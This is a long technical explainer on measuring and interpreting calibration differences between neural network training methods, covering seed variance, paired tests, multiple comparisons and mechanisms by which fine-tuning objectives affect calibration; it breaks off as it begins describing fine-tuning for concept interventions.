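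Researchers disagree about whether the initial weights or the order of the examples matters more. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, cites studies that support each view, including one by Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) in which the order mattered more. They may disagree partly because training amplifies any small difference. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing a single bit of the initial weights produced the full variation in predictions. Jordan replicated this but found that the effect depends on how long training lasts.

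*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the loss for a language model with 300 million parameters. It was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Each figure comes from five models, which is too few to tell which source adds more noise. But varying either one alone produced roughly 90% of the combined standard deviation, so fixing the other barely reduces the noise.

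Using one fixed seed for everything hides the variation between seeds without removing it. Bethard (*We need to talk about random seeds*, 2022) found that 24 of 85 language-processing papers did this, often to make their results reproducible. Bethard adds that a fixed seed does not guarantee reproducibility, because some software has given different results with the same seed, especially on graphics processors.

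### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose five baseline networks have ECEs of 4.1%, 3.2%, 5.0%, 3.8% and 4.4%, with a mean of 4.10%. Papers may attach any of three figures to such a mean, often with the same ± sign:

- The standard deviation measures how widely individual runs spread around the mean. Here it is 0.67 percentage points.
- The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or 0.67/√5 = 0.30 points.
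- The 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. For five runs the multiple is 2.78, which gives an interval from 3.27% to 4.93%. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true mean.

More runs shrink the standard error and the interval, but not the standard deviation. The multiple of the standard error is larger when there are few runs, because they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.26 for ten (the number Laguna and colleagues use) and 2.05 for thirty. An interval from three runs therefore extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.2 for five runs, 0.7 for ten and 0.4 for thirty.

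Confusing the standard deviation with the standard error can reverse a conclusion. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) present CalibFormer, a small network that recalibrates a language model using the labelled examples in its prompt. It usually helped, but on a dataset of Amazon reviews it raised the smooth ECE of Qwen3.5-9B, which was already well calibrated, from 4.3% to 6.3%. They describe the few differences of this kind as generally within the standard error. However, their tables list 0.8 and 1.1 beside these two results and label them as standard deviations, and each result is an average over ten seeds. If the label is right, the standard error of the difference is only √((0.8² + 1.1²)/10), or 0.43 points. The increase of 2.0 points is more than four times as large, so CalibFormer very probably made calibration worse here.

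### Variation between runs and test-set error

A test set is a limited sample, so all runs evaluated on it share part of its sampling error. If it contains unusually many hard cases, every run will look more overconfident than it is, and training more networks does not correct this.

Jordan's experiments help separate this shared error from variation between runs, although they concern accuracy rather than calibration. Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. In the longest of four training schedules, accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their advantage was mostly specific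 to the first set of images. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy between runs would be about 20 times smaller on unlimited new images.

Jordan's figures also make it possible to estimate the shared error. For a single run with an accuracy of 94.42% on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.9442 × 0.0558/10,000), or 0.23 points. The runs differ from each other by 0.15 points. Variances add, so the part that all runs share is √(0.23² − 0.15²), or about 0.17 points. In general,

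variance of the average = shared test-set variance + (variance between runs / number of runs)

The average of five runs therefore has a standard error of 0.19 points. Even an unlimited number of runs would only reduce it to 0.17.

There is also a way to predict the variation between runs in advance. Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each of them makes a mistake, which they linked to a form of calibration across runs. Jordan uses the same property to derive a formula for problems with two classes. If a share ε of runs gets a case wrong, the variance from that case is ε(1 − ε), and two runs disagree on it with probability 2ε(1 − ε), which is twice as much. If runs make independent errors, the variance in accuracy is therefore about

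error rate / (2 × number of test cases)

With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test cases, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points, so the accuracy of two runs of the same method could easily differ by a point.

ECE may not behave in the same way. In Jin and colleagues' three runs with Mistral-7B, the standard deviation was 0.7 points for accuracy and 12.1 points for ECE. One run can be more confident than another on nearly every case, and a larger test set does not average out this difference. Jordan also found real differences between runs when training was short or unstable, and when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Jin and colleagues' experiment had such a mismatch, since they trained on general instructions and tested on multiple-choice questions.

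Researchers can estimate test-set error with the bootstrap, which Bethard recommends for comparing models. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. They compute the difference between the two methods on these cases, repeat the process many times, and look at how much the difference varies. Both methods should use the same draw each time so that the error they share cancels. Repeated cases make each bin noisier and push ECE upwards, so the bootstrap suits the difference between two methods better than the ECE of either one.

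### A paired comparison

Now suppose that researchers fine-tune each of the five baseline networks and measure its ECE again:

| Seed | Baseline ECE (%) | Fine-tuned ECE (%) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 4.10 | 3.62 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

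An unpaired comparison treats these as ten unrelated networks. The standard error of the difference in means is then √(0.67²/5 + 0.44²/5), or 0.36. The t statistic, the difference divided by its standard error, is 0.48/0.36, or about 1.3, which is below the 2.31 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.35 to 1.31 points, so the data don't rule out that fine-tuning made calibration worse.

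A paired comparison uses only the five improvements. Their standard error is 0.30/√5, or 0.136, so t is about 3.5. This exceeds the threshold of 2.78 for five pairs, so the result is significant (p ≈ 0.02). The confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.86 points.

The mean improvement is 0.48 in both cases. The paired test is more sensitive because the networks with the highest ECE before fine-tuning also tended to have the highest ECE afterwards, with a correlation of 0.93. This reduces the variance of the improvement:

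variance of improvement = baseline variance + fine-tuned variance − 2 × covariance

Even so, five pairs are modest evidence. The t-test assumes that the improvements are roughly normally distributed, and five values are too few to check this. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test doesn't need that assumption because it uses only the signs and ranks of the improvements. But with five pairs, its two-sided p-value can't be below 0.0625, even if all five networks improve.

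### When pairing is legitimate

Researchers should choose the pairs before they see the results, and each pair should be independent of the others. Pairing helps only if the two members of a pair share a source of variation. Comparing each network with its own fine-tuned version meets these conditions if every pair starts from a separately trained network. Training both methods on the same simulated dataset also meets them if each pair uses a new dataset.

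Giving both methods the same seed number may not make their results correlated. If the networks have different architectures, the same seed gives them unrelated starting weights. Even with identical starting weights, long training can amplify small differences until the results are almost uncorrelated. A paired test is still valid in that case, but it is slightly weaker than an unpaired one, because the threshold for t rises from 2.31 to 2.78 and pairing does not reduce the noise. Matching runs after seeing their results is not valid. If researchers sort both lists by ECE and pair the best with the best, even unrelated runs will look strongly correlated.

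Another mistake is to fine-tune a single baseline network five times and treat the results as five independent pairs. If that baseline is unusually overconfident, all five improvements will be too large. The spread shows how much fine-tuning varies, but not whether another baseline would improve as much. Repeated random splits of one dataset have a similar problem, because their training sets overlap and an ordinary t-test treats the results as independent.

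### Averaged curves, averaged errors and ensembles

Papers with several runs often show a single averaged reliability curve, which can look much better than the curve for any single run. Suppose that among cases with a predicted probability of 0.7, the event happens 60% of the time in one run and 80% of the time in another. The average is 70%, which is on the diagonal, even though each run is off by ten percentage points.

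A larger example shows how averaging the curves, averaging the ECEs and averaging the predictions can give three different answers. Two runs predict a binary label for 800 cases:

| Cases | Run A | Run B | Average prediction | Positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 230 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 70 |

Run A gives 400 cases a probability of 0.7, and 60% of them are positive. It gives another 400 cases a probability of 0.3, and 40% of those are positive, so run A is overconfident. For run B, the corresponding frequencies are 80% and 20%, so it is underconfident.

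- The averaged curve passes through 0.7 at a prediction of 0.7 and through 0.3 at a prediction of 0.3, so it suggests an error of zero.
- Each run has a positive-class ECE of 0.10, so the average ECE is also 0.10.
- Averaging the two predictions for each case creates a new model, called an ensemble. It gives 0.7 to cases that are positive 77% of the time, 0.5 to cases that are positive 50% of the time, and 0.3 to cases that are positive 23% of the time. Its ECE is 0.05.

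Readers usually want to know how well calibrated a single network from this training method is likely to be, and the average ECE measures this. An averaged curve doesn't show it, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Drawing a thin line for each run avoids the problem.

The ensemble's ECE matters only to someone who plans to run several networks and average their predictions. Jordan cites earlier studies in which ensembles were better calibrated than single networks. If the members are overconfident on different inputs, averaging makes the predictions less extreme where they disagree. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) points out that an ensemble of models that all perform identically would be no better than one of them. An ensemble's Brier score is never higher than the average for its members, and in the example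 it is 0.20 compared with 0.21. If an ensemble of fine-tuned networks does better than a single baseline, the improvement could therefore come from averaging alone.

### How much calibration varies after fine-tuning

How much calibration varies across seeds depends heavily on the model. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) studied how well vision-language models, which match images with text, are calibrated on medical images. They adapted the models using a few labelled images and repeated the training with three seeds, keeping the data splits and settings fixed. On retinal photographs, the standard deviation of ECE ranged from 0.25 percentage points for BioMedCLIP to 2.49 for MedCLIP.

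They also propose a regulariser that pushes the correct class's logit further above the rest. It lowered average ECE on the retinal datasets from 6.7% to 4.9% for MedCLIP and from 3.9% to 2.8% for BioMedCLIP. BioMedCLIP's improvement is smaller but more convincing, because it is about four times the standard deviation between its runs, while MedCLIP's is less than one. These comparisons are rough because each standard deviation comes from only three runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

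Jin and colleagues found an even wider range with CALM:

| Model | Original ECE (%) | ECE in the main run (%) | Mean over three seeds (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 17.8 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 12.1 |

For Vicuna-7B and OLMo-2-7B, the improvement is far larger than the variation between seeds, and test-set error is a bigger concern. Vicuna-7B answers about 45% of a few thousand questions correctly, so its accuracy alone has a standard error of about one point. The 0.2-point spread between seeds does not include this error. Some of it cancels in the comparison with the original model, because both models answered the same questions.

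For Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B, the 95% confidence intervals for the three-seed means extend above the original ECE. However, CALM lowered ECE in all three Mistral-7B runs. One of three values cannot be more than about 1.15 standard deviations above their mean, so the worst Mistral-7B run had an ECE of at most 29%, compared with 33.5% for the original model. The same calculation for Llama-3.1 gives a limit of 21%, so one of its runs may have been worse than the original model. Jin and colleagues advise caution about the main results for both models.

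### Statistical significance and size

With many seeds, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. Dhar and colleagues used 30 paired seeds to test whether each part of CalibFormer was useful. For each simplified version, they computed the difference in ECE from the full version on each seed and used the Shapiro–Wilk test to check whether these differences looked normally distributed. They used a paired t-test if so and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test if not.

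One simplified version of CalibFormer used only two of the five inputs: the language model's confidence and whether its previous answer was correct. Its smooth ECE was 5.47%, compared with 5.41% for the full version. This 0.06-point difference was significant (p = 0.03) but small compared with the ECE of 18.12% without CalibFormer. The test was one-sided because Dhar and colleagues expected every simplification to make calibration worse. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. For the Brier score, the same comparison gave p < 0.001.

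Dhar and colleagues present the tests as a check against "random variation across training runs". In their main experiments, though, they trained one calibrator and evaluated it on 300 queries for each of the 30 seeds. These seeds show how results vary with the evaluation, but not how they would change if someone trained CalibFormer again.

### Choosing seeds and settings

Reporting only the best run makes a method look better than it is. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 0.67 points, the lowest ECE will be about one point below the mean on average. Comparing the best of ten runs of one method with a single run of an equally good method would therefore make the first method appear better.

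Bethard nevertheless considers it safe to tune the seed on validation data like any other setting. Jordan's results suggest that this often doesn't help. For standard training on CIFAR-10, a seed that does well on one set of images does no better than average on another. Jordan reports the same for accuracy when fine-tuning BERT-Base, a small language model. Fine-tuning the larger BERT-Large is less stable and produces networks that genuinely differ in quality, so training several and keeping the best does help. The large spread for Mistral-7B suggests that choosing among runs might help calibration in similar cases. Researchers would still have to report the chosen run's ECE on separate test data and give the baseline the same number of runs.

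The same applies to other settings. For each model in their main comparison, Jin and colleagues tried 12 combinations of learning rates for CALM and kept the one with the lowest ECE among those with acceptable accuracy. They do not state which data they used to choose, and the ECEs they list for the chosen settings are identical to their main results. If they used the test set, those results are too favourable. The three later runs used the same settings, so they reduce the influence of luck in a single run but not any bias from choosing settings that suit the test questions.

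Unequal tuning can also create a difference between methods. In a separate experiment with open-ended questions, Jin and colleagues first used one fixed setting for a rival method, and its average calibration error was 13.3%, compared with 6.7% for CALM. When they used the best of three settings for each model, the rival method's error fell to 11.1%. CALM's error was still lower, but a third of the original gap had come from the lack of tuning.

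Bethard also objects to comparing methods by varying only the seed, as 24 of the 85 papers did, because the seed is one of many settings and the results cover only a small part of what each method can do. An objective might improve calibration at one learning rate and worsen it at another, and running more seeds at the first learning rate would not reveal this. Varying only the seed is a reasonable way to test whether an objective helps in one set-up, but a claim that it helps in general requires varying the other settings too.

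### Multiple comparisons

Each additional test adds a chance of a false positive. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

Sharifdeen and colleagues compared their regulariser with seven alternatives, both on data similar to the training data and on data from other sources, for a total of 14 tests. Three tests had p-values below 0.05, but only one (p = 0.0005) was below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/14, or 0.0036.

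Their comparison with training without any calibration method also shows why counting wins can mislead. On data similar to the training data, the regulariser had the lower ECE in 10 of 12 settings, but the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.088. The two losses, both on tissue images, were larger than all but one of the wins. A sign test, which ignores the size of the differences, would have given p = 0.04. Choosing between such tests after seeing the data is another hidden comparison. The 12 settings are also not independent, since eight use the same four retinal datasets.

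### Checklist

For any reported difference in calibration between two training methods:

- Find out how many runs there were and what the seeds changed.
- Check whether the figure after ± is a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.
- Look for the mean difference and its confidence interval, using pairs if the study design justifies them.
- Check whether the study estimates test-set error separately.
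- Look at the reliability curve of each run, and make sure that the study does not compare an ensemble with a single network.
- Check that the researchers chose seeds and settings without using the test set, and tuned both methods equally.
- Count the comparisons, including different metrics and datasets.
- Judge whether the difference is large enough to affect a decision.

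## Why a fine-tuning objective can change calibration

Several mechanisms could in theory cause fine-tuning to improve calibration by more than random variation would, even when the objective doesn't mention calibration. Most of them reduce overconfidence.

### How overconfidence arises

Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the probability of the correct class is 1 for every case, which would take infinitely large logits. A network that already classifies every training case correctly can therefore still reduce its training loss by making its logits larger. Guo and colleagues suggested this as a reason larger networks are more overconfident.

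Suppose a network with two classes gets every training case right, with a logit of 2 in favour of the correct class. On new data it is right 90% of the time, with a logit of 2 in favour of whichever class it predicts. Further training then doubles all the logits, and later doubles them again:

| Logit | Confidence | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 90% | 0.327 | 0.019 |
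| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 90% | 0.418 | 0.082 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 90% | 0.800 | 0.0997 |

The predicted classes never change. The test loss is lowest at a logit of about 2.2, where confidence is 0.90, but the training loss keeps falling beyond that point because the model classifies every training example correctly. As the logits grow, confidence approaches 1 and the ECE approaches the test error rate of 10%.

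Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the weights of a linear classifier grow without limit when the training classes can be separated perfectly. Under gradient descent, the standard method of reducing the loss in small steps, the size of the weights grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction settles on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Accuracy on new data can therefore improve while the probabilities get worse.

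The paper also reports this pattern in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the norm, or overall size, of the weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) traced the rising loss to misclassified cases. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. After epoch 150, the loss on correctly classified test images kept falling, but the loss on misclassified ones rose enough to increase the average. The network was becoming more confident in its mistakes, and its ECE rose too.

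Fine-tuning can cause the same problem. Soudry and colleagues' proof also covers training only the last layer, if the activations it receives are fixed and separate the classes. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies in which well-calibrated pre-trained models tended to become less calibrated during fine-tuning. It also reports that calibration and the ability to tell classes apart usually peak at different points in training. A fine-tuning method could therefore change calibration just by stopping earlier or later than the method it is compared with.

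### Smaller logits and weights

An objective can reduce overconfidence most directly by keeping the logits small. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, added a penalty on squared logits to the loss of a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-100. The norm of the logits fell from 43.8 to 10.6 and the ECE from 13.95% to 5.52%, while accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Smaller logits did not always mean better calibration, though. A penalty on the logits' absolute values reduced the norm further, to 9.1, but the ECE fell only to 7.8%.

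Penalising the weights was harder to control. Moderate weight decay left the logits much larger than temperature scaling would have, and strong weight decay drove all the weights to zero.

A loss can also limit the weights without an explicit penalty. Mukhoti and colleagues studied focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy of each case by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class and γ is a positive number, so a case counts for less as p rises. With focal loss, the last layer's weights were larger than with cross-entropy early in training but smaller by epoch 250. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) adds a squared error term to cross-entropy and also reports much smaller weights in the last layer.

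An interpretability objective could change calibration as a side effect. In a linear model with logit z = w·x, the gradient of the logit with respect to the input is w, so penalizing this gradient penalizes the weights.

The gradient of the probability, by contrast, is p(1 − p)w, and p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 at a logit of 2 to 0.018 at a logit of 4. Doubling the weights moves the logit from 2 to 4 and reduces the gradient from 0.105w to 0.035w, so a network can reduce a penalty on this gradient by becoming more confident. Similar-looking gradient penalties can therefore affect calibration in opposite ways.

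### A smaller gap between training and test calibration

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the calibration error on test data into two parts:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The second part is the calibration generalisation gap. In their experiments, networks trained with cross-entropy had a training ECE close to zero, and the calibration gap was no larger than the gap between test error and training error. Together, these findings imply that

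test ECE ≲ |test error − training error|

For example, a network with a training error of 2% and a test error of 10% should have a test ECE of at most about 8%.

In Carrell and colleagues' main experiment, networks learned to distinguish cars from trucks in a large set of artificial images modelled on CIFAR-10. One network trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. Early on, its training and test ECE were both below 5%, even though its test error was above 20%. By the end, its training ECE was close to zero and its test ECE was close to its test error. When a network instead trained on new images in every epoch, its test ECE stayed at about 5% or less. Across several kinds of architecture, the gap between training and test ECE remained no larger than the gap between training and test error, but Carrell and colleagues say that neither finding is universal.

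Two theoretical results support this. Futami and Nitanda (2025) prove in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* that a binary classifier's calibration error on new data is at most its training calibration error plus a term that grows with the complexity of the model family and shrinks with more data. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) shows that a classifier that behaves similarly on training and test data also has a similar binned calibration error on both.

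An interpretability objective could narrow the gap between training and test performance by making it harder for the network to memorise its training cases. The network could still be poorly calibrated, because an added loss term can make it miscalibrated on the training data itself. For example, if a penalty holds confidence at 70% while the network gets 90% of both training and test cases right, there is no gap, but the expected calibration error (ECE) is 20%.

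### Perturbed activations

Fine-tuning for concept interventions changes a network's activations to match given concept values and trains the later layers on the altered activations. This resembles data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its inputs, such as cropped or flipped images. Carrell and colleagues list heavy augmentation among the changes that narrow the generalisation gap and tend to improve calibration.

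A small example shows when perturbations limit confidence. Suppose a positive training case has a single activation of 1, which the output layer multiplies by a weight w to get the logit. The loss, log(1 + exp(−w)), falls for as long as w grows. Now suppose training randomly changes the activation to 2.5 or −0.5, with equal probability. The average loss becomes

½ log(1 + exp(−2.5w)) + ½ log(1 + exp(0.5w))

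which is lowest at a w of about 0.8. The network then gives the original case a probability of 69%. But if the perturbed activations are 1.5 and 0.5, both are still on the correct side of zero and the weight can again grow without limit. Perturbations of this kind only stop the growth if they are large enough to push some cases across the decision boundary.

Concept interventions are not random, so the comparison with augmentation may not hold. If correct concept values usually move activations towards the correct class, they make the training cases easier, which tends to produce larger logits.

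### Less information for the output layers

Some interpretability objectives limit what the output layers can use. The strictest example is the concept bottleneck model, whose output layers receive only the concept values. Suppose 100 training cases have identical concept values and 80 are positive. The model must give all 100 the same probability, and cross-entropy is lowest when that probability is 80%. If the output layers had access to every activation, they might separate the 80 positive cases from the other 20 and push the probabilities towards 100% and 0%.

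But withholding information also makes a network less accurate if the information was useful, and its confidence then has to fall as well. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues describe this balance in a simple model with two equally common classes, whose features are normally distributed with the same spread around opposite means. A linear classifier in this model has two important properties:

- Its expertise level, a, measures how well its weights point in the best direction. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
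- Its confidence level, s, is the size of its weights relative to the spread of the data.

The classifier is calibrated exactly when its confidence level s equals its expertise level a. If both are 3, the error rate is 6.7%. If restricting information reduces a to 2 while s stays at 3, the error rate rises to 15.9% and every logit is 1.5 times too large. Temperature scaling with T = 1.5 would correct this completely. Restricting information therefore improves calibration only if it brings s closer to a.

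### Data the network has not memorised

A network that has memorised its training set makes almost no mistakes there for its output layers to learn from, but it makes mistakes at about the normal rate on held-out data. In the example at the start of this section, training the output layer on new cases, 90% of which the network gets right, would bring the logit to about 2.2 and make the network calibrated without an interpretability term. Temperature scaling uses held-out data for the same purpose but adjusts only one number.

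The benefit of fresh data may not last, because output layers can have enough parameters to memorise the new data too. A linear layer that receives 512 activations can separate any labelling of up to 513 cases if their activation vectors are affinely independent. Once the layer has separated the new data, its weights can start growing again. Fresh data should therefore help most when there is a lot of it and fine-tuning is short.

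### The proper-loss theorem

These mechanisms concern particular ways of changing a network, but *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a general condition. A binary classifier is close to calibrated exactly when no simple, smooth adjustment of its outputs would much reduce a proper loss.

Let f be the predicted probability of the positive class and y the outcome, 1 or 0. An adjustment replaces f with f + η(f). The function η must be 1-Lipschitz, which means that it never changes by more than its input does. The theorem relates two quantities:

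- The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in the Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve.
- The smooth calibration error, or smCE, is the largest possible average of (y − f)η(f) when η is 1-Lipschitz and stays between −1 and 1. It is related to smooth ECE but is not the same measure.

For any classifier and any distribution of data,

smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smCE

The proof starts by expanding the squared error. An adjustment η reduces the Brier score by

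2 × average of (y − f)η(f) − average of η(f)²

The reduction is at most 2 × smCE, because the first average is at most smCE and the second term can only make the reduction smaller.

For the lower bound, given any η, let β be the average of (y − f)η(f). Adding βη(f) to f and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 reduces the average squared error by at least 2β² − β² × (average of η(f)²). This is at least β², since η² is never more than 1. The best choice of η makes β equal to smCE, so the gap is at least smCE².

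For example, if a model always predicts 80% and the event happens 70% of the time, its smCE is 0.1. Lowering every prediction to 70% reduces the Brier score by 0.01, which equals smCE².

A similar result holds for cross-entropy, with smooth adjustments to the logits instead of the probabilities. Unless the logits are very large, these adjustments include temperature scaling with any T above 0.5. So a network is not close to calibrated if temperature scaling would greatly reduce its cross-entropy on new data.

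The theorem concerns the loss on new data, while training reduces the loss on the training set, so the theorem does not imply that training with a proper loss always produces calibrated probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why older image classifiers, which were trained repeatedly on small datasets, were less well calibrated than many newer models.

The model must also be able to represent the adjustments needed for calibration. Suppose positive and negative cases are equally common, and a feature is spread evenly between −3 and 1 in negative cases and between −1 and 3 in positive cases. The true probability of a positive is 0% when the feature is below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression on this feature can only fit a sigmoid curve, which cannot match these three steps, so it is miscalibrated even when its cross-entropy is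 as low as possible.

### Adding a term to the loss

The theorem also helps predict the effect of an interpretability term. Suppose training minimises L + λR, where L is a proper loss, R is the added term and λ is its weight. If the trained model f is the best available and the adjusted model f′ was also available, then

L(f) − L(f′) ≤ λ × (R(f′) − R(f))

Training can therefore miss a useful adjustment only if that adjustment would increase R. Błasiok and colleagues show that if no adjustment increases R by more than 1, the post-processing gap for the Brier score is at most λ and the smCE is at most √λ. With λ = 0.01, the smCE is at most 0.1.

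Interpretability terms differ in whether they prevent useful adjustments to the outputs. A concept loss that depends only on earlier layers prevents none, because adjusting the outputs does not change it. A penalty on logit size does prevent a useful adjustment if the network is underconfident, because the logits would have to increase.

With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and perfect training, the proper loss alone would give a calibrated model, and no added term could improve its calibration. An added term can help only because real data, networks and training fall short of these conditions.

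Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L_2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, extend the analysis to limited data. They study kernel methods, which fit flexible curves, with a penalty on the squared size of the fitted function. For one such method with a single input, a standard kernel and complete training, their result is approximately

smCE ≤ √λ + 30/√(nλ)

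where n is the number of training cases. The first term increases with λ because a strong penalty stops the model from fitting the data closely. The second decreases because the penalty limits overfitting. Even with a million cases and the best λ, about 0.03, the limit is 0.35, so the formula is more useful for showing this trade-off than for predicting the size of the error.

In experiments on artificial data, calibration error first fell and then rose as the penalty weight λ increased. With kernel logistic regression, the error then fell again, because an extreme penalty made the model predict the base rate for every case. The proofs do not cover deep networks.

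### How the effect can reverse

An interpretability objective can cause overconfidence if training uses true concept values that the model won't have when people use it. Suppose a concept and a label are each present in half of all cases and agree in 95% of them. An output layer trained on true concept values will be 95% confident. In use, it receives predicted concepts, which are right 80% of the time. If the errors are unrelated to the label, the predicted concept agrees with the label in only

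0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77% of cases

The model is therefore overconfident by 18 percentage points. Passing on the concept's probability of 80% instead of a yes or no reduces the overconfidence but does not eliminate it, because a linear output layer would still give the label a probability of about 85%. If a doctor supplies the true concept value, however, the model's confidence of 95% is correct, so the same model can be calibrated with interventions and overconfident without them.

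A penalty that is too strong can also make a network underconfident. In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy alone and with each of three regularisers, then fitted a temperature to each network. The temperature was 2.51 with cross-entropy alone, but 0.96 with label smoothing, 0.95 with a penalty on logits and 0.76 with focal loss. A temperature below 1 means that the network was underconfident, even though Wang and colleagues had set each regulariser to the strength that gave the lowest test ECE. Stronger settings could increase the ECE sharply.

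The best penalty strength decreased as the training set grew and the networks became more accurate. A penalty that improves calibration on a small, difficult dataset may therefore worsen it on a larger or easier one.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one part of the fine-tuning:

| Explanation | Test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
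|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller logits | Rescale the original network's logits to the average size after fine-tuning | ECE falls as much as with fine-tuning | Fine-tuning did not shrink the logits, or rescaling barely helps |
| Smaller generalisation gap | Measure error and ECE on training and test data, before and after | Both gaps narrow | Test ECE falls but the error gap does not narrow |
| Perturbed activations | Replace the concept-based changes with random ones of the same size | ECE falls as much | The improvement disappears |
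| Less information | Give the output layers the missing activations and retrain them | The improvement disappears | The improvement remains |
| Fresh data | Fine-tune on the same cases with cross-entropy alone | ECE falls as much | ECE does not fall |
| True concepts in training | Measure calibration with true and with predicted concepts | The model is overconfident only with predicted concepts | Calibration is similar with both |
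| Excessive penalty | Fit a temperature, then weaken the penalty | The temperature is below 1 and a weaker penalty lowers ECE | The temperature is 1 or higher |

More than one explanation can be correct at once. For example, random perturbations and fresh data can both shrink the logits, so a successful rescaling test would show that logit size accounts for the improvement, but not why the logits shrank.

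None of these mechanisms is specific to interpretability. Logit penalties, random noise, narrow layers and extra data can all limit overconfidence in a network trained without an interpretability objective. Showing that the concepts themselves matter would require a different comparison, such as fine-tuning with the real concept labels versus the same labels shuffled between cases. If calibration improves equally in both, the meaning of the concepts is not responsible for the improvement.

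## The experiment on fine-tuning for concept interventions

Laguna and colleagues presented their study at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They did not run the comparison with shuffled concept labels, but they compared six kinds of network, and the differences between them give some clues about what improved the probabilities. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the calibration result.

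Calibration was a side issue in the study, whose main aim was to make concept interventions work on a "black box", an ordinary network not designed to be interpretable.

### How an intervention works

The method splits a trained network into two parts. The earlier layers turn an input into a list of activations, z, and the later layers, g, turn z into a prediction. An intervention then has three steps:

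1. Train a probe, q, to predict the concepts from z, using validation cases with concept labels.
2. Given the concept values c′ that the user wants, look for edited activations z′ that fit those values but stay close to z.
3. Pass z′ through the later layers to get the new prediction, g(z′).

The second step chooses the z′ that minimises

λ × concept loss(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′)

where λ sets how strongly the edit must fit the concept values, and the distance is Euclidean in the main experiments.

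In one of Laguna and colleagues' illustrations, a network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter. The probe gives "fierce" a probability of 0.08 and "timid" 0.91. The user changes these to 1 and 0 and also corrects "muscle" and "walks". The network then predicts a grizzly bear.

The edit usually stops before the probe's prediction fully matches the value the user gave. Suppose a linear probe for one concept has a weight vector of length 5, and the correct value is 1. Moving z a small distance in the best direction lowers the concept loss by 5 × (1 − q) times that distance, where q is the probe's current probability. The move is worthwhile while λ × 5 × (1 − q) exceeds 1. With λ = 0.8, the value in the main experiments, the edit stops when the probe's probability reaches 75%. With λ = 3.2 it continues to 94%, and with λ = 0.2 it never starts.

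### The fine-tuning objective

Intervenability is the average amount by which interventions reduce the prediction loss:

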